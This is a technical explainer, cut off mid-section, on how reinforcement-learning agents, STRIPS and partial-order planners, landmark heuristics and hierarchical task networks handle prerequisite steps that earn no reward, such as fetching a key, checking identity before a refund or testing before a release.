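# How AI planning systems handle necessary sub-steps that have no standalone payoff

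## What makes a step necessary when it earns nothing?

Planning, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the process of finding a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Few goals can be achieved with a single action, so what an agent should do now depends on what it will do later. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* opens its treatment of planning with this point. An agent in this literature is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program, or a chatbot with access to a company's refund system.

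Many plans contain prerequisite steps, which are actions that must come before another action or the goal but earn no reward when the agent carries them out. Examples include fetching a key, checking a customer's identity before a refund, and running a test before a software release. If the agent skips such a step, the task may fail, break a rule, or go wrong because of a fault that the test would have caught. A system that chooses actions only by their immediate reward has no reason to take these steps, and planning and learning methods differ in how they give it one.

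### The key, the door and the room

Suppose an agent stands outside a locked room, with a key on the floor beside it. It can pick up the key, open the door, enter the room or wait. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the room and nothing for the other actions.

The vocabulary for such problems comes largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A state describes the situation, including everything about the past that affects the future. Here the state only needs to record whether the agent has the key, whether the door is open and whether the agent is inside. An action takes the agent from one state to the next, and the reward is the number it receives for that single transition. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as picking up the key, opening the door and entering. A policy is a rule that assigns an action,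 or a probability for each action, to every state, so it also covers states that the plan never visits.

Researchers use a grid version of this task as a standard benchmark. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. It receives 0 if it fails and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds, so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps receives 0.55. It gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. The example here simplifies the benchmark by leaving out the walking and giving a fixed reward of 1 for success.

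To compare a reward now with a reward later, the agent multiplies each future reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay after the next transition. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next transition, 0.9 on the second, and 0.81 on the third. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting is mathematically the simplest way to handle an interaction that may go on without limit, so it need not reflect any real impatience.

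The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. It equals the reward for the next transition plus 0.9 times the value of the state that follows, so one can compute values backwards from the goal.

| State | Best action | Reward for that action | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | Enter the room | 1 | 1 |
| Holding the key, door locked | Open the door | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
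| Start: no key, door locked | Pick up the key | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

At the start, the agent could pick up the key or wait for one step, and both actions earn zero reward. Picking up the key leads to a state worth 0.9, so the action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting leaves the agent where it was, in a state worth 0.81, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A step can therefore have positive value even when its reward is zero, and an agent that chooses by value will pick up the key without being rewarded for that step.

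The result depends on the discount factor. At 0, the agent counts only the next transition, so both actions are worth 0 and it has no reason to get the key. At 1, both actions are worth 1 because a late reward counts as much as an early one, so the agent has no reason to hurry. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this second problem. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and finds that the robot does not improve.

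The figures in the table also assume that the agent acts well afterwards. Under a policy that picks up the key and then stands still forever, holding the key is worth 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a human version of this problem, taken from Jackson and Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and must first accept the commission. But he is very unlikely to write the review after accepting, so the reason for writing it may not fully carry over to accepting the commission. An untrained learning agent is in a similar position because it does not yet open doors reliably. The key is therefore worth little under its present policy, and a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere, gives the agent few chances to discover that the key could be worth more.

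### Valuable, necessary, and wanted for its own sake

Even a high value does not show that a step is necessary, because necessity depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose the room in the example also has a window, and the agent can enter through it by a route of five actions, the last of which gives a reward of 1. At the start, that route has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Picking up the key still has a value of 0.81 and is still the best choice, but the task no longer depends on it. The difference appears only when one removes the key from the agent's options. The value of the start then drops from 0.81 to 0 without the window, but to 0.656 with it.

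*Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a step that is useful but not necessary. A robot earns 1 for each empty can it collects. Going home to recharge earns 0, while searching on a low battery risks a reward of −3 if the robot has to be rescued. Recharging may well be the best choice, but the robot could also stand still and wait for someone to bring it a can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a medical example. A doctor is sure to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A second drug, if given, would neutralize the first and then combine with it to form a third, which also relieves the pain. The second drug would be part of the cause of the relief, but it would be superfluous because the first drug would have relieved the pain on its own. A necessary means cannot be superfluous in this way, because the end does not come about without it.

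An agent, or the person it works for, may pursue a goal for its own sake (a terminal goal) or because it helps to reach something else (an instrumental goal). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with an AI assistant that watches a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice looks the same whichever kind of goal she has. If she enjoys vegetables more, eating them is a terminal goal, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, eating them is an instrumental goal. She may even dislike them, and a healthier ice cream would serve her better.

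In the running example, being in the room is the terminal goal and having the key is an instrumental one. Terminal goals naturally belong in the reward and instrumental goals in the value, so designers commonly give prerequisite steps zero reward on purpose. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises them to use the reward to express what they want achieved, and to put knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if that meant losing the game.

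### Three kinds of necessity

Getting the key is the easy case, because the environment's rules fix the order of steps. It is causally necessary, meaning the agent cannot reach the goal without it. In the grid task of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for example, the agent unlocks the door with a "use" action, which works only when the agent has the key and stands directly in front of the door.

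Unlike the key, an identity check before a refund is a rule-required step, one that a procedure demands although the final result can come about without it. The refund system may well pay out whether or not anyone has checked who is asking. If an agent gets a reward of 1 when the refund goes through, and the discount factor stays at 0.9, paying at once is worth 1, while checking first and then paying is worth 0.9. The same calculation that favored the key therefore favors skipping the check.

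Whether the check is necessary depends on how the goal is described. The money can arrive without it, but a refund that complies with company policy requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists registering for a conference as a means that fulfils a precondition for attending. If nobody guards the door of the lecture hall, registration is likewise unnecessary for getting in but necessary for attending within the rules. An agent rewarded only for the money's arrival is working towards that alone, whatever its designer intended.

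A test before a software release is an information step. It leaves the software unchanged but gives the agent information that can change what it should do next. For the calculation to work, the state has to include that information.

A step that only gathers information, such as a test before a release, is worth taking only if the agent acts on the result. Suppose one release in ten contains a serious fault, a sound release has a reward of 1 and a faulty one −5, and the test finds every fault. Releasing without a test is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Testing first, and releasing only if the test passes, is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.81, where the first 0.9 is the discount for the extra step. An agent that runs the test but releases whatever the outcome gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is worse than not testing. Testing is also the worse choice if only one release in a hundred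 is faulty, because releasing at once is then worth 0.94 and testing first about 0.89.

One action can belong to more than one kind. An identity check is also an information step, since the customer may be someone else, and a company may require the software test even when the odds do not favour it. In practice, the kinds differ in what happens when an agent skips the step. An agent without a key discovers the omission at the door, in the same run. An agent that skips the identity check for an honest customer issues the same refund as one that made the check, and the omission appears only in the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations. If one release in ten is faulty, skipping the test does no harm nine times out of ten, so short experience tends to favour skipping it.

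Someone who judges an agent by its final results would also catch the missing key every time, the missing test in about one release out of ten, and the missing identity check only when an impostor asked for money.

### How the steps go wrong, and in which systems

The simplest failure is skipping the step. An agent can do this even if it never skipped the step in training, as a corridor task in *Breaking Habits* (2025) illustrates. The corridor has seven positions, with a key at the beginning and a door at the end. Reaching the door with the key earns a reward of 1, reaching it without the key earns 0, and every time step subtracts 0.01. The agent can observe its position and whether it has the key. But every training run starts at position 2, close to the key, so an agent that follows the best route always has the key by the time it reaches position 3. From there on, it can learn to act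 on position alone. If such an agent is placed at position 6 without the key, it heads straight for the door.

An agent may also treat a required step as optional, performing it when there is no reason not to and skipping it when it takes time or reduces reward, as in the refund example, where the check reduces the value by a tenth. This is sensible if the step is a test that seldom finds anything. If a rule requires the step, skipping it is a violation, and occasional violations are harder to notice than constant ones.

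The opposite failure is to pursue the step for its own sake, as when an agent keeps collecting keys or running tests without moving on to the goal they were meant to serve. Marklund and colleagues describe one cause. Common methods of learning a reward function from human choices tend to assign high reward to states from which people expect good things later, even when those states provide no reward themselves. The learned function then treats a state's value as reward, so the agent may score highest by repeating the step instead of pursuing the goal.

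How likely each failure is depends on how the system represents the task, and three families of systems do this very differently. A symbolic planner receives an explicit model of the task and searches it for a sequence of actions before acting. The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* define a formal version with no reward. Each action has a cost, 1 by default, and a defined outcome only in the states where it applies. Opening the door has no outcome in a state without the key, so any valid plan must include getting the key first. The facts an action requires, such as having the key, are called its preconditions.

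A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without such a model. It tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, so it has to discover from experience that the key matters.

A language-model agent runs a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the trace so far, then writes the next action. Ordinary software executes the action and adds the result to the trace. The model's information about keys, refunds and tests comes from its training text and its instructions. Unless a designer adds a safeguard, the loop doesn't prevent the model from writing the refund command first.

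## How does a symbolic planner find the steps that a goal requires?

A symbolic planner starts from a written description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The usual notation comes from the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a robot planning program that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced in *STRIPS*. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) had set out the design in a technical note, also titled *STRIPS*, while they were still writing the program.

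### The task in STRIPS notation

A STRIPS action has preconditions, an add list of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that stop being true. In the original program, a precondition was a logical formula, and a theorem prover checked whether it followed from the current description of the world. For pushing a box, the formula required the box and the robot to be in the same place.

Later work often uses a simpler version, in which a state is just a set of facts. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, a paper first published in 2004, define the result of an action *a* in a state *s* as

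(*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), provided that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*.

In words, if all the preconditions are in the state, the new state contains the old facts plus the added ones, minus the deleted ones. If a precondition is missing, the result is undefined. The key-and-door task then looks like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | agent outside, key on floor | agent has key | key on floor |
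| Open the door | agent outside, agent has key, door locked | door open | door locked |
| Enter the room | agent outside, door open | agent in room | agent outside |

At the start, the agent is outside, the key is on the floor and the door is locked. The goal is the single fact that the agent is in the room. Neither the actions nor the goal includes a reward.

The planner assumes that an action changes only the facts it lists as changing. This convention was a large part of the original design. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit axioms for everything an action left unchanged, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After each move, it might have to prove again that a particular box was still in the same place. This difficulty of describing what stays the same is known as the frame problem.

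### Working backwards from the goal

Nilsson and Fikes proposed that a planner compare the current state with the goal and look for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action is not yet applicable, making it applicable becomes a new subproblem. A planner could instead try every applicable action from the start, and then from each resulting state, until it reaches the goal. Nilsson and Fikes rejected this method because a robot may have a great many applicable actions at any moment.

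In the example, the goal is for the agent to be in the room, and only entering adds that fact. Entering requires the agent to be outside, which is already true, and the door to be open, which becomes a subgoal because it is not yet true. Only opening the door achieves this subgoal, and that requires the key, so having the key becomes the next subgoal. Picking up the key achieves it, and all the preconditions for that action hold at the start. The plan is these actions in reverse order: pick up the key, open the door, enter.

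The key gets into the plan because a later action has a precondition that nothing else satisfies. The backward search would never consider picking up an umbrella next to the key, even if that were just as easy, because no action in the chain requires an umbrella. A planner may also give each action a cost to help it choose between plans, but a high cost for picking up the key would not remove that step, because no plan works without it.

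### Causal links and threats

Instead of a fixed sequence like the plan above, a partial-order planner works with a set of steps and puts two of them in order only when it has a reason to. It builds the plan by gradually adding actions and constraints, a process Weld (1994) calls refinement in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*. It begins with two artificial steps: a start step that supplies the initial facts and a finish step that requires the goal. It then finds and repairs flaws until none remain.

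One kind of flaw is an open precondition, a fact that some step requires and no step yet supplies. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, describes the repair. The planner finds an action that can produce the fact and can come before the step that needs it. The action may already be in the plan, or the planner may have to insert it. The planner then creates a causal link, which records the supplying step, the fact and the step that uses it. Two links are central to the example:

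- Pick up the key → (agent has key) → Open the door
- Open the door → (door open) → Enter the room

The fact in a link must also stay true from when one step supplies it until the other step uses it. A third step that could delete the fact in between is called a threat. Suppose the agent must also leave the key in a drop box outside the door. Posting the key requires the agent to be outside with the key, adds the fact that the key is in the box, and deletes the fact that the agent has it. If the agent posted the key right after picking it up, it could no longer open the door.

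*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003) lists the possible repairs. Demotion moves the threatening step before the step that supplies the fact. Promotion moves it after the step that uses the fact. When an action still has unspecified objects, the planner can also separate the two facts, for instance by requiring the agent to post a different key. With only one key, the planner cannot use separation, and it cannot use demotion because the agent must pick up the key before posting it. The planner must therefore use promotion and place posting after opening the door.

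Posting also requires the agent to be outside, and entering the room deletes that fact. Entering is therefore a threat to the link that supplies the fact, so the planner must place entering after posting. The full order is now to pick up the key, open the door, post the key and enter, and the planner worked it out without being given any of it in advance. Such interactions can make a planner fail if it solves its goals one at a time, as in the Sussman anomaly, a well-known block-stacking puzzle.

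Causal links also store the reason for each step, which is useful when circumstances change. Suppose a colleague opens the door before the agent sets off. The start step can now supply the open door directly, so the agent's own step of opening it has no outgoing link and can be dropped. Picking up the key can also be dropped for the same reason, unless the plan includes posting the key in the drop box. In that case, the pick-up step still has a link to the posting step and stays in the plan. A planner that only refines will not make these deletions, because it only adds to a plan. Removing steps requires either retraction, which Weld distinguishes from refinement, or a separate pass over the finished plan.

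A reward-based agent's value for holding the key, 0.9 in the earlier example, is a single number with no record that the key is for the door. If the door is already open, the agent has to recalculate the value to discover that the key no longer helps.

### Facts that every plan must make true

A causal link explains why a step belongs to one plan, but another plan might reach the goal without it, as the route through the window does in the earlier example. To find out whether a step is necessary, a planner has to consider all plans.

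A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves the task. Initial facts and goal facts are trivially landmarks. In the example without a window, having the key and the door being open are also landmarks, and these are the informative ones because they are not part of the goal. With a window, neither is a landmark. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar task, in which an agent in a corridor must fetch a key from one end and open a lock at the other. The goal is only that the lock is open, but an automatic procedure uses the action descriptions to identify holding the key as a landmark.

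Landmarks are facts rather than actions, so the agent does not always need to achieve them on purpose. If opening the door always switches on a light, the light being on is a landmark even though nothing depends on it. Richter and Westphal (2014) report in *The LAMA Planner* that Zhu and Givan therefore singled out causal landmarks, which are facts that some action in every plan requires as a precondition. Having the key is a causal landmark, unlike the light being on.

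Planners also work out the order in which landmarks must become true. Richter and Westphal restate three kinds of ordering from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues. They differ in how close together the two facts must be, and in whether the rule holds every time or only the first time:

| Ordering of fact A before fact B | What holds in every plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A is true at some time before B is true | Having the key comes before being in the room, though the agent may post the key in between |
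| Necessary | A is true immediately before B, every time B becomes true | The door is open immediately before the agent gets into the room |
| Greedy-necessary | A is true immediately before B, the first time B becomes true | The agent has the key immediately before the door first opens, though it could later push the unlocked door open without it |

Every necessary ordering is also greedy-necessary, and every greedy-necessary ordering is also natural. Necessary orderings are the simplest to state, but planners generally look for greedy-necessary ones because they can find many more landmarks that way. The usual question in planning is how to reach a fact for the first time, and the definition of a necessary ordering excludes any ordering that has a later exception.

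Other orderings, called reasonable orderings, save effort but are not compulsory. If the key is away from the door, it is reasonable to fetch it first, because an agent that goes to the door without it will have to leave and come back. A plan with that detour is still valid. In some tasks such detours are unavoidable, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that forcing a planner to obey the reasonable orderings in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle would rule out every solution. Their method only suggests these orderings to the planner.

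### Why landmarks are hard to find exactly

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. The problem is this hard because the question of whether a task has any plan at all, which is itself PSPACE-complete, can be recast as a question about whether one fact is a landmark.

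A button can be added to any planning task so that, if the agent presses it at the start, one further action achieves the whole goal. The fact that the agent has pressed the button is a landmark exactly when the original task has no plan, because only then must the agent use the button to succeed. A fast, exact test for landmarks would therefore also be a fast test for whether any task has a plan. Conversely, a test for whether a task has a plan can be used to test for landmarks, because a fact that is false at the start is a landmark if removing every action that adds it leaves the task without a plan.

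To check whether a fact is a landmark, planners simplify the task. They remove every action that adds the fact and erase the delete lists of the remaining actions, so that no action can make a fact false. They then apply actions until no new facts appear, which takes polynomial time. Erasing delete lists can only make a task easier, so if the goal is still out of reach, the fact must be a landmark.

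To test whether having the key is a landmark, the planner removes the action of picking it up. The agent is then outside a locked door, and no action it can take adds a new fact. The goal is therefore unreachable, so having the key is a landmark. If the model also includes a window the agent can enter through, the agent can reach the room without the key, and the planner correctly rejects having the key as a landmark.

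The test never accepts a false landmark, but it can miss a true one. Suppose there are two doors to open and two keys, each of which fits both doors but gets stuck in the first lock it opens, so the agent needs both keys. But once the planner erases the delete lists, a key stays in the agent's hand after use, so one key opens both doors and the test misses the other key.

Running the test on every fact would be wasteful, so Hoffmann and colleagues first collect candidates by working backwards from the goal facts. For each goal fact, they look at the actions that could achieve it earliest. Any precondition that all these actions share becomes a candidate, and they repeat the process for each new candidate. Looking only at the earliest actions can produce mistakes. For example, if a road map has a short route from A to D through E and a longer one through B and C, E becomes a candidate because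 the earliest way to reach D is from E. The test then removes E because the longer route still works.

### What landmarks contribute to the LAMA planner

LAMA, the planner that Richter and Westphal describe, uses landmarks to estimate how far a state is from the goal. It collects candidates in a similar way but considers every action that could be the first to make a fact true, so it needs no separate test to remove false landmarks. It also finds disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts where at least one must become true. If a parcel can travel on either of two planes, being on one or the other is a landmark, even though being on a particular plane is not. To keep the number manageable, LAMA considers only sets of up to four facts of the same type.

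Its estimate is the number of landmarks that the agent still has to achieve. In the key-and-door task, the landmarks are having the key, opening the door and being in the room, so the count starts at 3. It falls to 2 when the agent gets the key, to 1 when the door is open and to 0 when the agent enters the room. Picking up the key therefore counts as progress immediately, even though the task gives no reward for it.

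The count can also go back up to 3. If the agent posts the key before opening the door, LAMA marks the key as required again, because the agent must hold it immediately before the door first opens. Repeatedly picking up the key and posting it therefore makes no net progress.

LAMA won its track at the 2008 International Planning Competition. The track had 270 tasks in nine domains, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. A planner's score for each solved task was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, so a perfect total was 270. Richter and Westphal later recalculated the scores using better plans they had found, which gave LAMA 227. The next best planner, a baseline that the organisers ran and that ignored action costs, scored 169.

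Landmarks were only one of LAMA's features, so Richter and Westphal also ran the planner without them. Every version used a second estimate, based on the length or cost of a plan for the task without delete lists, and kept searching for better plans until time ran out.

| What the estimates measured | Solved without landmarks | Solved with landmarks | Score without landmarks | Score with landmarks |
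|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of remaining actions | 254 | 254 | 220 | 229 |
| Cost of remaining actions | 224 | 249 | 194 | 217 |
| Both, as in LAMA | 223 | 252 | 201 | 227 |

Landmarks helped little when the other estimate was already good, but a lot when action costs made it unreliable. In a domain that models a printing system with several print engines, the cost-based estimate favoured transporting each sheet to a low-cost printer, even if that printer could not produce the right image. LAMA's landmarks included the requirement that each sheet carry the correct image at some point. With landmarks, LAMA solved 23 of the 30 printing tasks instead of 16. Landmarks alone were not enough. With the landmark count as its only estimate, the planner solved between 185 and 189 of the 270 tasks.

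In another domain, landmarks made the first plans worse. The task was to schedule a factory's products so that as few orders as possible were open at once, since each open order takes up storage space. Every order has to be started at some point, so starting one always reduced the landmark count. Landmark counts don't reward waiting or using less of a resource, so LAMA tended to start all the orders early. Its first plans scored about 14 out of 30, compared with 20 without landmarks, though the gap nearly closed once it had searched for better plans.

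### Steps that a procedure demands

All these methods find steps that other steps depend on, so they miss a step that only a rule requires. Suppose the only precondition for paying a refund is that the agent has found the order. A planner with the goal of paying the refund will plan to look up the order and pay, even if a rule also requires the agent to check the customer's identity. The check adds the fact that the agent has checked the identity, but no action needs that fact, so no causal link leads to the check. The fact is also not a landmark, because a plan can reach the goal without it.

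One remedy is to make the completed check a precondition of paying. The real refund system would still pay without the check, but in the model the check is now as necessary as the key. Another remedy is to state the rule separately as a trajectory constraint, which is a condition on the whole sequence of states.

Hierarchical task network planning takes a different approach. The planner receives a task to perform rather than a set of facts to achieve, and a person writes methods that break the task down into smaller ones. A method for handling a refund might contain these sub-tasks, in this order:

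1. Find the customer's order.
2. Check the customer's identity.
3. Pay the refund.

The planner replaces each larger task with the sub-tasks of a suitable method, and repeats this until only actions that the agent can carry out directly are left. In the standard form, a sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it was produced this way. Going straight from the order to the payment, without the identity check, is therefore not a valid plan, even though every action in it is possible and the money arrives. The plan must include the identity check because the method lists it, even if neither the later actions nor the goal depend on it.

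This makes the method's author responsible for the rule. If the sub-tasks had no fixed order, the planner could schedule the check after the payment. If someone added a second method for small refunds without the check, the planner could choose that method whenever its conditions were met. The method also does not record what the check is for, so if the same customer asks for a second refund a minute later, a hierarchical planner will repeat the check unless the author has provided for this case. A planner that relies on causal links can detect that an earlier step has already supplied the fact it needs.

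Basic STRIPS planning also needs help to include steps that gather information, because it assumes a fully specified initial state and a single predictable result for each action. A test before a software release cannot reveal anything new in such a model, which already specifies whether the software has a fault. The planner includes the test only if someone makes it a precondition of the release or lists it in a method. Planners that handle incomplete information can represent the benefit of a test directly.

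### Preconditions missing from the model

A planner can consider only the preconditions in its model, and no model lists everything that could stop an action from working. To open the door, the agent needs the key, but it also needs the lock not to have rusted, the key not to break, and nobody to have pushed a cupboard against the other side. The computer scientist John McCarthy named this the qualification problem.

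Suppose the person who wrote the example forgot to list the key as a requirement for opening the door. The planner works back from being in the room to the door being open, and then to the action of opening it. That action now requires only that the agent is outside and the door is locked. Both are true at the start, so the plan is to open the door and enter. This plan is correct for the model but shorter than the real solution, because picking up the key, like picking up the umbrella, is now an available action that no other action needs. The landmark test also finds that picking up the key is unnecessary, because the agent in the model can still reach the room when that action is removed.

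When the agent carries out this plan, the door does not open. Replanning from the unchanged state produces the same plan, because the model has not changed. The agent can break out of this loop only if a person corrects the model or the system can learn preconditions from failures.

An omission can also make an unnecessary step look necessary. If the model contains the key but not the window, the planner will find that the key is a landmark. The proof is sound for the model, but in the real building the agent could climb in through the window. If the key is lost, the planner will report that the task is impossible.

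If the author of the refund model forgets to make the identity check a precondition of paying, the planner leaves the check out. The refund still goes through, so no error prompts anyone to correct the model.

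## What goes wrong when sub-steps are planned separately?

A planner that works on each part of a goal separately can go wrong even if its model is complete. The parts conflict when achieving one destroys something that another needs. One action may also serve several parts, and the planner will miss that saving. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, argues that researchers have paid much more attention to the conflicts. The best-known example of a conflict involves three blocks.

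### The Sussman anomaly

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is to build a tower that meets two subgoals, A on B and B on C. The agent moves one block at a time, and both the block and its destination must be clear.

Suppose the planner starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. C is in the way, so the agent moves C to the table and then puts A on B. Now B has to go onto C, but A is on top of B. The agent must take A off, which undoes the first subgoal.

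The agent can put B on C in one move, because both blocks are clear, so starting there looks easier. That move leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three, and the agent has to take B off C to reach A.

| Move | A on B first | B on C first | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoes move 1) | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (undoes move 2) | C to the table | A onto B |
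| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

The three-move plan interleaves the subgoals. The first move frees A so that it can later go on B, the second puts B on C, and the third puts A on B. The longer plans also build the tower, and Nau points out that the puzzle wouldn't concern anyone who was satisfied with an inefficient plan.

Counting finished subgoals is a poor guide to progress here. Putting B straight onto C finishes one subgoal but leaves the agent four moves from the goal, up from three at the start.

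The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, whose thesis, Sussman (1973), presented a problem-solving program called HACKER. HACKER first planned as if it could achieve the subgoals independently, then used debugging routines to repair the plan. A partial-order planner can avoid the mistake by using causal links. C must be clear before it can be moved, and putting B on C means it is no longer clear. B must also be clear before it can be moved, and putting A on B means it is no longer clear. Both blocks are clear from the start step, so the planner cannot place the threatening moves before that step and must place them after the moves they threaten. This leaves only the three-move order.

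### When putting the subgoals in order is enough

Many sets of subgoals cause no such trouble if the planner achieves them in the right order. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, gives the example of laying a table. The tablecloth needs a clear table, so it goes on first, and the glasses, plates and silverware can follow in any order. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls subgoals serialisable if there is an order in which a finished subgoal never has to be undone to achieve the others. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) gives the same definition, citing a 1987 paper by Korf, but adds that the order must always work.

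The word "always" matters for the three blocks. The three-move plan puts B on C before it puts A on B, and it undoes neither. But the agent can also put B on C in a way that buries A, and a planner considering only this subgoal will choose that way because it takes one move instead of two. Knowing the right order is therefore not enough if the planner achieves the first subgoal the wrong way.

When actions are irreversible, the same mistake can make the task impossible. For example, the agent with the drop box must post its key before entering the room, because it has no action for leaving. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, call such an ordering forced, because an agent that achieves the later goal first can never achieve the other. But a planner can follow the ordering and still fail, because the quickest way to post the key is to do it before opening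 the door, and then the agent can't get in.

Koehler and Hoffmann prove that deciding whether two goals have a forced ordering is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether a task has a plan. Deciding whether they have a reasonable ordering, one that merely avoids detours, is also PSPACE-hard. Their planner uses a faster test that finds some reasonable orderings. They also observe that most benchmark tasks of the time had no forced orderings.

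Sometimes a better choice of subgoals removes the conflict. Korf notes that block towers cause trouble because the usual statement of the goal omits that the bottom block, C, must be on the table. If "C on the table" is added as the first subgoal, a planner can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything.

No such addition is known for Rubik's Cube, where every published method disturbs pieces that are already in place. Korf tested whether counting finished pieces at least indicates progress, using a smaller cube with 3,674,160 states that are, on average, 8.76 moves from the solution. He tried four measures, including the number of pieces in their correct position and orientation. For almost every score, the average distance stayed within 10% of 8.76, and the states that scored closest to the solved cube were further from it than average.

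Korf addressed this by having a program learn fixed sequences of moves, called macro-operators. A sequence may disturb pieces that are already in place, but by the end it restores them and places one more. The planner can then take the subgoals one at a time again, though the solutions are longer.

### One key and two doors

Planning subgoals separately also distorts estimates of how much work remains. Suppose an agent must open two doors with the same key. Getting the key takes 5 steps and opening each door takes 1, so the whole task takes 7 steps. Adding up separate plans for each door gives 12, because the steps for getting the key are counted twice.

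A planner usually cannot work out the true cost of every state it considers, so it estimates the cost from an easier version of the task. The standard choice is delete relaxation, which erases the delete lists, as in the landmark test. Bonet and Geffner (2001) explain in *Planning as heuristic search* that the lowest-cost plan for this relaxed task never costs more than the lowest-cost plan for the real one. Finding that relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Bonet and Geffner's planner, HSP, therefore estimates the cost of each fact separately.

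A fact that is already true has a cost of 0. For any other fact, the planner looks at each action that adds it, sums the action's cost and the estimated cost of its preconditions, and keeps the lowest total. Bonet and Geffner give every action a cost of 1, but the same rule works with other costs. In the example, having the key costs 5, so each open door costs 5 + 1 = 6.

The planner must then combine the two sixes. Adding them treats the subgoals as independent, so it counts the key twice. Taking the larger one never overestimates, but it ignores the second door.

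| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Add the separate costs | (5 + 1) + (5 + 1) | 12 |
| Take the larger cost | the larger of 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Add the cost of each landmark | 5 + 1 + 1 | 7 |
| Divide the cost of the key between the doors | (2.5 + 1) + (2.5 + 1) | 7 |

The errors grow with the number of doors. With ten doors, the true total is 15, while adding gives 60 and taking the largest still gives 6.

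Double counting can also lead a planner to the wrong plan. Suppose a hardware shop sells disposable lockpicks for 4, each good for one door. For either door alone, a lockpick is better than the key because 4 + 1 is less than 5 + 1. A planner that handles each door separately therefore buys two lockpicks, for a total of 10, when using the key for both doors would total 7. The key is worth fetching only because it opens both doors, which the planner misses when it considers one door at a time.

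Landmarks, the facts that every plan must make true, avoid the double counting in the original example because having the key is a single landmark, however many doors depend on it. But adding up landmark costs can still overestimate the true cost when one action achieves several landmarks. If the key works a switch that opens both doors at once for a cost of 1, the true cost is 6, but counting each open door separately gives 7.

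Cost partitioning handles both cases by dividing each action's cost among the estimates that use it, so that the shares never exceed the full cost. The estimate for each door can include 2.5 of the key's cost, and each estimate that uses the switch can include half of the switch's cost. If every estimate is a lower bound under these reduced costs, their sum is a lower bound on the true cost. How close the sum comes to the true cost depends on how the costs are divided. With lockpicks on sale, charging the whole key to the first door gives an estimate of 5 for that door, because a lockpick is then cheaper than the key, and 1 for the second. The total of 6 is a valid lower bound, but an even split would give a closer one of 7.

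Crude addition can still be useful because a planner uses its estimates mainly to choose between states, and an estimate that is much too high can still rank them well. At a 1998 planning competition, HSP used this method and solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, while the other three planners solved 63 or 64 each. HSP often took longer or found longer plans, and in the next round, which had 15 problems, it came second.

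Delete relaxation can also give the wrong cost. If keys get stuck in the first lock they open, the agent needs two of them and the true cost is 12, but the relaxed task still costs 7. The additive estimate of 12 happens to be right here.

### Pursuing the next landmark when outcomes are uncertain

Landmarks can also serve as subgoals. The planner then looks for a way to reach the next landmark and leaves the final goal for later. In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) tested how strongly a planner should favor the next landmark over the final goal when actions have uncertain outcomes.

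They first had to find landmarks in tasks with chance events. Their method treats every possible outcome of an action as a separate action the planner could choose. Any successful run of the real task is then also a plan in this simplified task, so a fact that all such plans make true must also become true in every successful run. Ordinary landmark-finding programs can therefore be used unchanged.

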